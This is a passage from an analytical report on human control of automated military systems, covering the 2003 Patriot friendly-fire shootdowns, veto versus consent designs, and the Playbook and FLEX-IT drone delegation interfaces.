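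In the busier session, people at this level asked for an average of 27 delays, compared with five at the manual level. Each suggestion removed one clash but could create another later, so operators who followed the advice often had more rearranging to do. Some kept asking for the same delay until the deadline passed, trying to perfect the schedule for all four drones while individual drones needed help immediately.

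The display also highlighted a clash 15 minutes away as strongly as one five minutes away, although the distant one was much less likely to happen. Cummings and Mitchell found that operators allowed for this when they had time, but treated all the predicted clashes as equally likely once under pressure. Operators with timelines also tended to neglect the map. Some sent drones straight through threat areas, or tried to fire because the timeline showed a target was due, even though the drone was circling over a different one.

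In the quieter session the active level did no worse than the others. Mitchell and colleagues caution that its failure may be specific to their design, which did not limit the number of warnings or show how uncertain they were. They considered the plain timeline the most dependable of the four. The result is a good reason to test predictive displays under heavy load, but it is weak evidence against prediction in general.

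### How Patriot came to fire by itself

Patriot combines a radar, missile launchers and a control van from which a small crew runs the battery. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began studying it in the late 1970s and later led the laboratory's investigation of the 2003 shootdowns. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it (management by consent). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (management by exception).

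Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, a high risk of mistakes was acceptable. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where its radar also picks up friendly aircraft. When the Army introduced it in 1984, the official guidance was that crews should not use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to direct each step of the response.

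The Army was confident in the automation because of its success in 1991. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, adds that training consisted largely of drills and taught crews to trust the system "without question". Army tests had already shown that the software sometimes misidentified what it was tracking, but these findings did not reach the training courses.

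### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, reports that the symbol on the crew's display indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight towards them. The battery sent an electronic "friend or foe" query and got no reply. The crew launched a missile in self-defence, and it killed both people in the Tornado.

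The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley's 2007 report gives less than ten seconds, but in a passage about ballistic missiles, and he does not say when the count begins. The inquiry's figure seems more reliable, because it had the Tornado's flight recorder and statements from witnesses in both forces. The inquiry also concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

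Neither account specifies the firing mode. According to the British inquiry, the crew launched the missile, and Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes soldiers acting on the computer's recommendation. A person therefore seems to have approved this shot. (The inquiry uses "autonomous" to mean that the battery was operating apart from its headquarters, not that it fired by itself.) If so, requiring human consent failed to protect the Tornado because the crew had learned to give it whenever the system classified something as a threat.

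### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. According to *Patriot Wars*, they had batteries put their launchers on standby, so a battery could stay in automatic mode but could not fire.

On 2 April, two batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile to their command centre. Hawley writes that there was no missile, only a false track that investigators later attributed to interference between radars. The officer in charge at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and only the launchers' standby status prevented a launch. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired. The interceptor used its own seeker to search for the missile and instead found a US Navy F/A-18 returning to an aircraft carrier. The pilot, Lt. Nathan White,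 died.

This was a mode error involving two settings. The officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what "ready" would do in that mode. The standby rule, which was meant to add a human decision, had turned a routine order into a command to fire.

The official account differs on the officer's intention. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes a US Central Command summary in which the command centre had to launch an interceptor quickly and ordered the battery to "launch status". In that account, the officer meant to fire and was wrong about the target. Hawley's account explains more of the sequence, including why an order to get ready led to a launch, but it is his reconstruction of what the officer was thinking.

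### What a better interface could have prevented

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found three kinds of failure in the friendly-fire incidents. The equipment for telling friend from foe performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot batteries and other air-defence systems lacked a common picture of the sky. Patriot's displays, software and operating rules did not suit a war in which nearly everything in the air was friendly.

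In the Tornado's case, identification failed first. The aircraft's transponder should have answered the Patriot battery's encrypted query, but it had a fault unknown to the aircrew, probably a loss of power that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and a descending Tornado fitted it. According to the Ministry of Defence, a reply to the encrypted query would have prevented the engagement, so no change to the display was needed to prevent it.

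The battery also lacked its own communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly. The planners of the return route had also not allowed for the Patriot batteries' locations.

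A working transponder would probably not have saved the F/A-18 because, according to Hawley, the system was firing at a track that did not correspond to a real aircraft. Data from other radars might have exposed the false track. Even with the false track, a display that made clear that "ready" meant "fire" could have prevented the launch. The interface was therefore a larger cause of the F/A-18 shootdown than of the Tornado shootdown.

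The Defense Science Board counted nine ballistic-missile engagements and about 41,000 coalition sorties during the 30 days of the war. With so few missiles among so many aircraft, even an excellent classifier produces dangerous false alarms. If the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, and nearly a third of the "missiles" it reported would be friendly aircraft. A crew that had watched it handle thousands of flights correctly would have good reason to trust it in general, but could be badly wrong to trust its alarms.

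### Does a veto count as control?

A veto is useful only if the operator can tell a bad decision from a good one. US Patriot units engaged 11 targets in the war, and nine were enemy missiles. A crew with no information except the software's output could have approved all 11 engagements and shot down two friendly aircraft, or vetoed all 11 and let nine missiles through. Approving everything would have been the sensible choice, so operators who don't use a veto are not always complacent.

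Giving operators more time helps only if they also get new evidence. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, so that operators do not simply rubber-stamp it. The MIT participants had up to 30 seconds and an explicit message that the target was off the list, and some still let the software fire. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. A five-second minimum would have changed neither outcome, and the proposal excludes time-critical defensive systems, which would presumably include Patriot. The minimum might still help where software would otherwise leave operators almost no time.

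If the crew had waited, the Tornado's changed flight path would have given them new evidence. A choice between "fire" and "don't fire" did not suit that situation. The crew needed an easy way to hold fire for 20 seconds and look again, and a clear indication of how long they could safely wait. Hawley similarly complains that automatic mode gives operators few chances to influence an engagement once it is under way. In this report's terms, the system had poor directability.

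In the F/A-18 case, by Hawley's account, the officer did not know there was anything to veto. Operators could still have aborted the interceptor in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not doing so. Hawley considered this unfair and a product of hindsight. Central Command eventually decided no disciplinary action was warranted, according to a 2004 news report by Thomas Ricks in the AI Incident Database. An operator who believes a missile is heading for an enemy has very little control, even if the technical ability to stop it in its last seconds is enough to assign blame.

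A veto can still be useful. The MIT participants cancelled most of the strikes they should have cancelled, and people who fired by hand did no better. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that management by exception may be unacceptable for releasing weapons but suitable for reconnaissance, where mistakes do less harm.

### The cost of waiting for a person

Defenders of automatic fire reply that waiting for human approval can also get people killed. The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence in 2003 a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths. Requiring human approval might have let some through. Operators who checked each missile could be overwhelmed in a saturation attack, when many arrive together. Hawley, who is more sceptical of automation than most, accepts that highly automated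 operation is necessary in such attacks.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force imposed the opposite policy, prohibiting Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so this drawback never became apparent.

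This reply is strongest for ballistic missiles. It is weaker for the Tornado, where the Patriot crew had longer to decide, but it still applies, because a crew that waited for a second look could have been killed if the symbol had been correct. How long to wait depends on how likely the alarm is to be false. With more than 4,000 friendly sorties for each enemy missile, a false alarm was much more likely than the crew's training suggested. The same battery could reasonably use automatic mode during a missile barrage and require consent when most of the traffic is friendly, provided that everyone in the chain of command knows which mode is on.

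The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to support it. Hawley doubts that this is enough. He argues that a poorly trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice, whatever the rules require. Vigilance is also a problem. The general who asked for his investigation described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." During a 2006 test of upgraded Patriot software, friendly-fire errors like those in Iraq were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley's 2007 report. The crews had not met their training targets beforehand. The new software did not make up for this poor preparation, and the test does not show how properly trained crews would have performed with it.

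The MIT experiment suggests a more reliable way to stop a strike. People used the veto box in only five of the 13 correct cancellations. In the other eight, they removed the withdrawn target from the drone's plan, although this took more steps. Changing the plan did not depend on catching a 30-second countdown, and it left the software with no strike to carry out.

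## How a play turns one command into a plan

Editing a drone's plan, as people did in the MIT experiment, works only if the operator can find the relevant part of the plan and change it quickly. Playbook is a way of building a control station around such a plan. Christopher Miller, Robert Goldman, Harry Funk and Raja Parasuraman developed it from the late 1990s, and Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002), in *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams*, applied it to teams of uncrewed vehicles. (Christopher Miller, of the company Smart Information Flow Technologies, is not the Miller who wrote the ALOA thesis.)

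Playbook imitates how people delegate to each other. In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller describes a supervisor who stays responsible for the outcome but gives the subordinate some authority over how to reach it. The supervisor can give loose or detailed instructions, and must know the subordinate's limits. The two also need a common language for tasks. In Playbook, that language is a model of the tasks, which the operator's screen and the planning software both use.

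### Tasks within tasks

The model is a hierarchy with plays at the top. Each play breaks down into sub-tasks, which can often be done in several ways. The lowest sub-tasks are actions that a vehicle's control software can carry out directly.

*Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) describes a play called "Overfly target", which photographs a place from the air. Its sub-tasks include getting an aircraft airborne, flying it to the target and taking the photograph. The software can get an aircraft airborne by launching one or by requisitioning one already flying. Flying to the target breaks down further into a series of waypoints. An operator can therefore call the whole play, order the sub-tasks one at a time, or enter each waypoint.

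A play's name also excludes some ways of reaching the same result. In American football, a "Hail Mary" sends many players far downfield while the quarterback throws a long pass to one of them. As *Trust and Delegation* (Miller, 2014) points out, the players can run in endless patterns and still be playing a Hail Mary. But if the quarterback runs with the ball instead, it is a different play, even if it gains as much ground. Similarly, a drone that photographs a building from three kilometres away might get a usable picture without carrying out "Overfly target".

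An operator and a vehicle may share a list of tasks but have different information about the place. *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots* (Young and Kott, 2016) gives the example of a soldier who tells a group of robots to watch a shed behind a building. The robots' map may have no object labelled "shed", or the robots may not have made a map yet. At a fixed site like an air base, a map already exists, so the operator can avoid the problem by clicking on it.

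### What the operator can specify

Miller lists five kinds of instruction that a supervisor can give. The examples here apply them to a building on the air base.

| Instruction | Example | What the software has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Find out whether anyone enters building A" | Achieve it by any available means |
| Plan | "Fly a drone to building A and circle it" | Follow it, whatever the outcome |
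| Constraint | "Don't fly along the main road" | Avoid that action or state |
| Stipulation | "Use drone 3" | Include that action or state |
| Policy | "Watching the fence matters more than saving fuel" | Weigh options by these priorities |

For the first four, the software must report if it cannot comply. An operator can also combine them, for example by calling a play and adding a stipulation.

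A goal and a plan can lead to different results. If fog covers building A, software told to circle the building will keep circling even though the fog blocks its camera, while software told to detect visitors should try something else, such as a ground sensor. The early Playbook prototypes accepted plans and stipulations but not goals, so a play could run exactly as ordered and achieve nothing useful. Miller thought adding goals would take only a slight change to the task model, along with related changes to the screen and the planner.

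### How the planner fills in the rest

The prototype that Miller describes in most detail, developed with Honeywell Laboratories, planned missions for teams of combat drones. It offered three plays: interdiction, airfield denial and suppressing enemy air defences. Planning an attack on an airfield went like this:

1. The operator chooses "Airfield Denial". The task model already specifies that this includes flying in, attacking and flying out, so the operator doesn't have to.
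2. The operator clicks on the map to set four places that the play requires: the target, the home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point.
3. If the operator wants more control, menus open up the sub-tasks. The operator might choose the aircraft, have them fly in dispersed instead of in formation, or limit their height on take-off.
4. The operator presses "Finish Plan". The planner checks whether the partial plan is feasible and expands it into one that the aircraft can execute. It can call on specialised tools, such as software that optimises routes.
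5. If no plan satisfies all the instructions, for example because the target is too far away for the aircraft's fuel, the planner reports this to the operator.

Steps 1 and 2 involve five selections, and five was also the fewest that Miller needed to produce a workable plan for several aircraft.

The planner uses constraint propagation, which means that each choice removes other options incompatible with it. Choosing a distant target rules out aircraft without the range to reach it, and choosing one of the remaining aircraft may rule out the longer routes. The menus can then show only feasible options, so the operator does not have to find workable combinations by trial and error.

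### Watching building A, with and without constraints

Suppose the air base has four drones. Each can reach building A by a northern route, a southern route or the main road, and can watch it by circling or by hovering in front of the door. The operator can call the play "watch building A" alone, or add instructions to use drone 3, which has a thermal camera, and to stay off the main road, where a helicopter is about to fly.

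| Choice | Bare call | Call with two constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Operator: A | Operator: A |
| Drone | Software: any of four | Operator: drone 3 |
| Route | Software: north, south or main road | Software: north or south |
| Way of watching | Software: circle or hover | Software: circle or hover |
| Possible plans | 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 | 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 |

Two extra instructions cut the possible plans from 24 to four. The operator has settled the two questions that mattered, but still doesn't know whether drone 3 will come from the north or the south.

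At 10:00, the operator adds that the drone must arrive by 10:10. Drone 3 is on the ground and needs four minutes to launch. The flight then takes nine minutes by the northern route, seven by the southern route or five along the main road. Only the northern and southern routes are permitted, and they would get the drone there at 10:13 and 10:11, so no plan meets all three instructions. The operator can accept a one-minute delay, send a different drone or allow the main road, which would get drone 3 there at 10:09.

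The planner cannot make that choice well, because it has no information about how dangerous the helicopter makes the road or how much a minute matters. But it can make the operator's choice easier by offering an alternative, such as "drone 3 can arrive at 10:11 by the southern route". This shows the operator the trade-off in one solution, whereas "no plan possible" would leave them to guess which instruction to drop.

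### Revising a plan in flight

Once the plan is complete, a separate part of Playbook, the event handler, sends it to the vehicles' control software and makes small adjustments as the vehicles carry it out. If a gust pushes drone 3 off its route, the event handler can correct the course without involving the operator. But if a strong headwind will make the drone miss its deadline, a course correction isn't enough, because the plan no longer does what the operator asked.

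In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller writes that a real-time version of the planner would need to keep checking whether equipment failures, headwinds or enemy action had made the plan unworkable, and report it if so. The airfield prototype only planned missions in advance. Miller was still working on making plays respond to current conditions, for example by leaving out the take-off if the operator calls a play for a drone already in the air.

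An explicit plan also helps the software decide what to report. In *Trust and Delegation*, Miller cites a study of anaesthesiologists who supervise several subordinates at once. They review the initial plans and receive periodic updates, but only a significant departure from the plan interrupts what they are doing. Similarly, a control station can alert the operator only when drone 3 is off schedule. This could reduce the unnoticed waiting seen in the MIT experiment, but only for departures that the software can detect. The operator would get no alert if a drone followed its plan but was watching the wrong building.

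### Less work in exchange for less certainty

Miller and Parasuraman relate three properties of an automated system: how competent it is, how much work it gives the operator, and how unpredictable its behaviour is to them. If the system's competence stays the same, the operator can do less work only by accepting less predictable behaviour. A call to watch building A with no further instructions takes the least effort, but the software may carry it out in any of 24 ways.

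Unpredictable behaviour is a problem when the software makes a choice that the operator cares about, such as using the main road when a helicopter is coming. If all 24 plans are acceptable, narrowing them down is wasted effort. A more competent planner would let the operator specify less. If the planner had the helicopter's flight plan and avoided the road by itself, the operator could safely use the bare call.

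A better display cannot remove the trade-off either. Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, argues that automation cannot save people mental work if they have to be aware of everything it is doing and why. An operator who reads an explanation of every turn drone 3 makes saves little or no effort compared with choosing the turns.

Delegation lets the operator decide how much to specify for each task. When things are quiet, the operator might choose the drone, the route and the camera direction. When three alarms sound together, the operator may only have time to name the play. The operator can also name just the play and then review the plan before it starts, which takes longer but gives a better idea of what the drone will do.

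Letting the software change the level of automation by itself could undermine this. Freedy, Weltman and colleagues (2007), in *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload*, warn that if automation adapts without the user's approval or knowledge, the unpredictability may outweigh its benefits, so they want the operator to be in charge of the changes. Yet their proposed interface, for one soldier controlling several ground robots, combines operator control with automatic changes, and can switch automation on or off according to events and the operator's performance. The paper describes a design and a planned test, so it does not show whether operators would find the combination confusing.

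### How much authority comes with a play

When an operator calls a play without further instructions, the software decides many of the details, but the operator can still require to see the plan before it is carried out. In *Using Delegation as an Architecture*, Miller therefore separates the breadth of a task from the authority to carry it out. Until then, Playbook had mostly varied only the breadth. It developed any plan that fitted the operator's instructions, then submitted it for approval before or during execution.

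Miller proposes seven levels of authority. With "full" authority, the software plans and acts without reporting back. With "inform" authority, it must report what it did, and with "override" authority, the operator can also step in. With "approval" authority, it must wait for the operator to agree to a plan. With "recommend" authority, it only proposes plans, and the operator decides who carries them out. With "monitor" authority, it comments on what the operator is doing. With "none", the operator has not delegated the task. Override corresponds to management by exception and approval to management by consent, both described earlier.

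Different parts of a single play can give the software different levels of authority. The software might need approval to launch drone 3, have full authority over its route, and only recommend where to point the camera. Miller suggests standing rules for some tasks, such as never letting the software release a weapon without approval. The level can also depend on the vehicle. In Miller's example, the software may freely use a drone that belongs to its own company of soldiers but needs approval to use one that belongs to the battalion.

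The drawback is a greater risk of mode errors. An operator who remembers that drone 3 needs approval to launch may forget that it can change its route without approval. Miller also acknowledges that override authority may be unworkable in some systems, because a person may not be able to intervene in time, or may make the system unstable by intervening.

### Plays in a game of capture the flag

The first substantial evidence for playcalling came from RoboFlag, a simulated game in which two teams of robots try to capture each other's flag. In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (2005), Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues ran three experiments in which one person supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. Depending on the experiment, operators could direct their robots with automated plays, manually set waypoints,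 or both. The interface was a simple form of Playbook, so the experiments tested the benefit of choosing how to delegate more than they tested the planner.

In the first experiment, the opponent played either offensively or defensively, and the operator could not predict which. The delegation interface increased the share of missions that succeeded and shortened the time they took. Plays should help in this kind of situation because the operator has to change what several robots are doing at short notice.

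The second experiment tested whether operators benefit from having manual control as well as plays. They performed better when they could use both flexibly, which is good evidence against replacing manual control with a set of plays. However, this flexibility slightly increased the workload they reported, even in a simple game.

The third experiment compared eight interfaces that differed in how abstract the operator's commands could be and in whether a play could apply to one robot or several. People did better with the flexible interfaces than with the restricted ones when there were four robots, but not when there were eight.

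The result for eight robots matters most of the three to anyone hoping that delegation will let one person control many vehicles. An operator with eight robots has half as much time for each as an operator with four, and choosing between a play and a waypoint uses some of that time. With enough robots, the time spent choosing could cancel the benefit of a better choice. The game may also have become too hard for any interface to make a difference. Drones watching buildings usually need less frequent decisions than robots chasing a flag, so the limit for them may be well above four, but the experiment does not show where it lies.

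Parasuraman and colleagues also built a computer model of the operator's tasks and ran it repeatedly with random variations. Its estimates of how workload differed between interfaces closely matched the data from people. A model like this could help designers reject overly demanding interfaces before recruiting anyone to test them. It would be less helpful for predicting whether operators choose the right play.

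### When no play fits

Designers write plays for situations they expect, so an enemy has good reason to create ones they don't. The operator might then have no suitable play, or one that nearly fits. A play that nearly fits may be more dangerous, because the operator can call it and see the drones set off as usual. For example, if intruders reach building A through a tunnel, a drone circling outside would carry out its play correctly without seeing them.

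Playbook lets the operator give commands at a lower level of the task hierarchy. If "watch building A" doesn't suit the situation, the operator can call some of its sub-tasks, or abandon the play and enter waypoints. Young and Kott similarly describe starting with a play and then giving an individual robot a different task when needed. The second RoboFlag experiment supports this approach, since operators did better when they could combine plays with manual control.

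When a play doesn't fit the situation, the operator has to notice and still be able to do the work by hand. Miller's team ran three experiments on these "non-optimal play environments" with US Army sponsorship. The concern was that operators who regularly used plays might become complacent, expect the play to work, trust the automation over other evidence or lose practice at manual control.

Fern, Draper and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control*, cite this work among studies in which Playbook improved performance and workload compared with manual control or automation of single vehicles. In their own experiment, they expected the value of plays to depend on how well the available plays suited each task. A better average can therefore hide worse performance on tasks that the plays don't suit. Suppose operators take 60 seconds to respond to any event by hand. With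 plays, they take 40 seconds for the 95 events in every 100 that the plays suit, and 120 seconds for the other five. Their average falls to 44 seconds, but they take twice as long in the unusual situations where help may matter most.

A fair test would give the same unforeseen event to people who have been using plays and people who have been working manually, after enough ordinary events for the first group to come to rely on plays. If an experimenter introduces an ill-fitting play every few minutes, participants will learn to look for one, which operators on a quiet base would have less reason to do.

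### Too many plays and too many choices

Choosing how to delegate also takes work, which may be why ALOA participants who set their own level of automation analysed images slightly more slowly. Freedy and colleagues list extra or uneven workload and slow switching between tasks as possible drawbacks of delegation interfaces. They say many interfaces seemed beneficial at first but turned out to have problems because nobody had tested them properly.

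Miller replies that operators only have to go into detail when they think it worthwhile. A bare call is fast, and levels of authority have defaults, so the operator doesn't have to set them every time. This answers much of the objection for an operator with a few slow-moving vehicles. It is less convincing for the soldier in Young and Kott's main example, who leaves three to five robots and five to ten sensors guarding a building while fighting elsewhere. That soldier may have no time to decide which details matter, and will then get whatever the bare call produces.

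A large set of plays could also be hard to remember. The hierarchy reduces this problem because variations don't need separate names. If a play has four steps and each can be done in three ways, it has 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 versions. A flat list would need 81 names, while Playbook needs one name and menus with 12 options in total. Operators could in principle also define a new play by changing an old one, although Miller's airfield prototype did not allow this. Operators still have to remember what each name covers, which becomes harder when a station has plays for several kinds of vehicle, as AFRL's later IMPACT station does.

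### Instructions that nobody gives

A play depends on rules that nobody states when calling it. Miller observes in *Trust and Delegation* that a football captain doesn't have to tell the team not to shoot the opposing players, because everyone already shares the rules of the game and of society. These background rules, which Miller calls a "backplane", keep instructions short and help people act sensibly when a play fails. A quarterback who cannot throw the Hail Mary may run with the ball instead, because the aim is still to gain ground.

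Software has only the background rules that someone has built into it. Many drones already have a few, such as returning to a set point if they lose their control signal or raising an alert when fuel is low. Miller wants planners to account for these rules before a play starts. A play that would use up a drone's fuel reserve should prompt a warning, and one likely to destroy the drone, a request for confirmation.

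Miller accepts that delegation is "not a panacea", because explicit orders and background rules can still combine in unexpected ways. Suppose drone 3 is watching building A, under orders to stay off the main road, when it loses its control signal. Its built-in rule sends it straight back to the launch point. If the shortest route is along the main road, the drone will fly into the helicopter's path unless the designers made the operator's constraint apply to the return flight too.

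## FLEX-IT, the Air Force prototype for moving between control modes

Playbook's operator has to describe what the drone should do, whether in broad terms or in detail. For some tasks, such as looking behind a parked lorry, flying the drone manually may be quicker. FLEX-IT (Flexible Levels of Execution-Interface Technologies) combines manual flying, plays and the modes between them in one control station. Air Force headquarters paid for the work, which, according to Ruff and Calhoun, started with a literature search and interviews with drone operators about which plays might be useful.

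FLEX-IT follows Playbook's model of human delegation. Christopher Miller, one of Playbook's developers, worked on FLEX-IT with AFRL. The goal in *Enabling Dynamic Delegation Interactions with Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Miller, Draper and colleagues, 2013) was to let pilots redirect and override drones as easily as they would well-trained subordinates.

### Four ways to fly one drone

*Adaptable Automation Interface for Multi-Unmanned Aerial Systems Control* (Calhoun, Draper and colleagues, 2013) lists four control modes, from stick and throttle up to plays. A US Air Force patent granted in 2016, *Method and apparatus for operator supervision and direction of highly autonomous vehicles*, describes what appear to be the same four modes for flying the drones in the team's simulator.

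| Mode | What the operator specifies | What the automation supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Every movement of stick and throttle | Nothing beyond moving the control surfaces to match |
| Noodle | Heading, altitude, speed and duration for each stretch of path | The flying along that path |
| Micro-play | One manoeuvre of less than a minute, such as a new altitude or a turn relative to a named target | The flying for that manoeuvre |
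| Play | A task, by voice command | A plan, a route and a series of automated steps |

The middle two modes are only loosely ordered, because the software treats each approved stretch of noodle as a micro-play. Even the top mode begins with the operator's command, so the four modes cover manual control and playcalling but not what this report calls fully autonomous mode.

### Drawing a path with the stick

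According to the patent, the existing ways of telling a drone where to go next have drawbacks. A fixed holding pattern is quick to order but very limited. Waypoints can take the drone anywhere, but entering them takes many selections and produces a coarse path of straight legs. The noodle lets the operator draw curves with the stick and throttle instead. It is named after a line on the map that sticks out of the nose of the drone's symbol and bends.

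The map can show two such lines. The "predicted noodle" is the path the drone will fly over the next minute or so if nobody intervenes. The "directed noodle" is a path the operator is proposing.

To draw a stretch of flight path, the operator flips a selector that disconnects the stick and throttle from the drone, which keeps flying on autopilot. Moving the stick sideways sets how much the drone's heading will change by the end of the stretch, and moving it forward or back sets the change in altitude. The throttle sets the speed, and a button on it makes the stretch longer or shorter. The drone doesn't follow the new path until the operator presses a confirmation switch.

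Suppose a drone is flying north at 50 metres per second, and the operator asks for a 90-degree right turn and a climb of 120 metres over 60 seconds. The autopilot divides the change into small equal steps, so the drone will turn 1.5 degrees and climb two metres every second. The map shows the path as a quarter-circle three kilometres long. After confirming it, the operator can add another stretch, such as 40 seconds due east, which extends the path by two kilometres.

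The software works out the line by flying a simulated copy of the drone along the requested path. If the operator asks for a tighter turn than the drone can make, the line shows the wider turn the drone would fly. The simulator can run 10 to 15 minutes of flight in about a tenth of a second.

The noodle also suits a slow data link. A two-second delay in commands makes it impractical to fly a tight curve by hand, but hardly affects a path for the next few minutes. The line alone doesn't show the aircraft's surroundings, so it could run into a hill without warning the operator. The patent mentions warnings about high ground and restricted airspace, and symbols for uncertainty due to turbulence, only as possible additions.

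### Taking control and handing it back

Suppose a drone is on its way to watch the air-base gate when a lorry stops there, with its rear doors hidden by the guardhouse. A change of control might go like this:

1. The operator has called the play by voice and clicked on the gate. The planner has chosen a route, and the drone is following it. The display shows the play's name and the predicted path, and that the stick is not controlling anything.
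2. The operator assigns the stick to manual flight. The display must now show that the stick is live, which drone it moves, and whether the play is on hold or cancelled.
3. The operator flies round the guardhouse, looks at the doors and sees crates of vegetables.
4. The operator gives control back. Before letting go, they need to see whether the drone will resume the play or continue on its present heading, and by what path.

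In FLEX-IT's simulator, icons in the lower left corner of the map showed whether the stick was flying a drone, moving a camera, drawing a noodle or doing nothing. The camera picture was in a separate view, so an operator flying by it would have to look away to check the mode. A copy of the icon on the picture would help.

AFRL later asked 18 drone pilots what they would need to see when collision-avoidance software takes control from them. *Selected US Air Force Human Factors Research of Interest to FAA* (Draper and Bartik, 2016) reports that all of them wanted the system's status throughout, a countdown to the takeover, the heading and altitude of the manoeuvre, and the intended path. The countdown matters more here than in FLEX-IT because the FLEX-IT operator starts each change.

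The pilots disagreed about what should happen afterwards. Eight wanted the aircraft to return to its flight plan by itself, and ten wanted it to hold its heading and altitude. Either rule could work, but a pilot who expects the wrong one may turn to another drone while this one flies away from its task. For taking control back, seven thought a "complete" message was enough, while five wanted the pilot to perform a physical action. The physical action seems safer, because a message can appear while the pilot is looking elsewhere. Thirteen wanted to override the software with one click, and four preferred to enter commands through the flight management system as usual.

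With several drones, taking control of one can also mean switching to a camera view of an unfamiliar place. In an earlier AFRL experiment, described by Ruff and Calhoun, people switched between the cameras of two distant drones in three ways. In the first, the picture changed at once. In the second, the view rose to about 12,000 feet in half a second, paused for two seconds and took five more to descend to the other drone's camera. In the third, people could steer the high view themselves and choose when to descend.

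The transition helped people decide which way to move the new camera, though it made them wait several seconds. The results favoured letting them steer the high view, although Ruff and Calhoun say a longer automatic pause might work as well. A delay of several seconds is reasonable when an operator is finding their bearings at the gate, but not when the second drone is about to hit something.

The team also looked to video games for ideas. Alion Science & Technology reviewed them but found little that helped, partly because few games involve switching between supervision and direct control.

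### What the evaluations measured

In the first evaluation of FLEX-IT, nineteen drone operators judged it from storyboards and a demonstration simulation. Their ratings and comments were favourable, and they considered it promising as an intuitive way to work with automation and move smoothly between levels of control.

The team then extended the design to several drones and ran it on a laptop. Pilots and gamers each used it for 90 minutes while thinking aloud, and filled in questionnaires. They also found it promising, but thought that its usability and flexibility needed improvement, even though flexibility was the purpose of the design.

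In one evaluation, pilots gave the noodle one of the top two ratings on a five-point scale as a likely aid for controlling several drones. They thought it would be useful for steering around an area that had suddenly become restricted. A pilot at Creech Air Force Base who flew a single drone said it would have helped on a mission he had just finished.

Calhoun, Ruff and colleagues (2013), in *Multiple Remotely Piloted Aircraft Control*, measured how long people took to draw paths with the noodle. Ruff and Calhoun describe this as a smaller experiment and do not give the number of participants. Most paths took less than a minute. The team compared these times with an estimate of how long flying the same paths by hand would take, and concluded that the noodle saves about 90% of the operator's attention in typical operations.

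The percentage of time saved by drawing a path instead of flying it depends heavily on the path's length. If drawing takes 45 seconds, it saves 90% of the time on a path that takes 450 seconds to fly, but only 25% on one that takes 60 seconds.

The estimate also assumes that the operator ignores the drone after drawing the path, and does nothing else while flying by hand. According to the US Air Force patent, neither is quite true. Suppose the operator checks the drone for five seconds every minute on the 450-second path. Seven checks would add 35 seconds, for a total of 80. If the same operator could spend a fifth of the time on other things while flying by hand, manual control would take 360 seconds of attention. The saving would still be 78%.

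A more serious omission is a comparison with waypoints. An operator supervising several drones would rarely fly a 450-second path by hand if they could enter waypoints and look away, and the noodle saves only the difference in entry time over waypoints. The patent says the noodle is about ten times faster than existing methods for specifying a path. But the only comparison it describes is with hand-flying, and ten times faster is the same ratio as a 90% saving, so this may be the same result restated.

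None of these three evaluations measured mission outcomes, such as how many intruders the operator found or how long drones waited for attention. They give good reason to think that operators would accept FLEX-IT and could draw paths with it quickly. The RoboFlag game described earlier provides more useful evidence that mixing plays with manual control improves results, although its manual mode used waypoints instead of a stick.

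### The case for a station without modes

However, a review sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found drawbacks to offering several levels of control. For *An Assessment of Pilot Control Interfaces for Unmanned Aircraft*, Williams (2007) surveyed 15 drone systems from nine manufacturers, most of which offered several levels. Williams saw two drawbacks: choosing a level is a distraction, and the pilot may forget which one is on.

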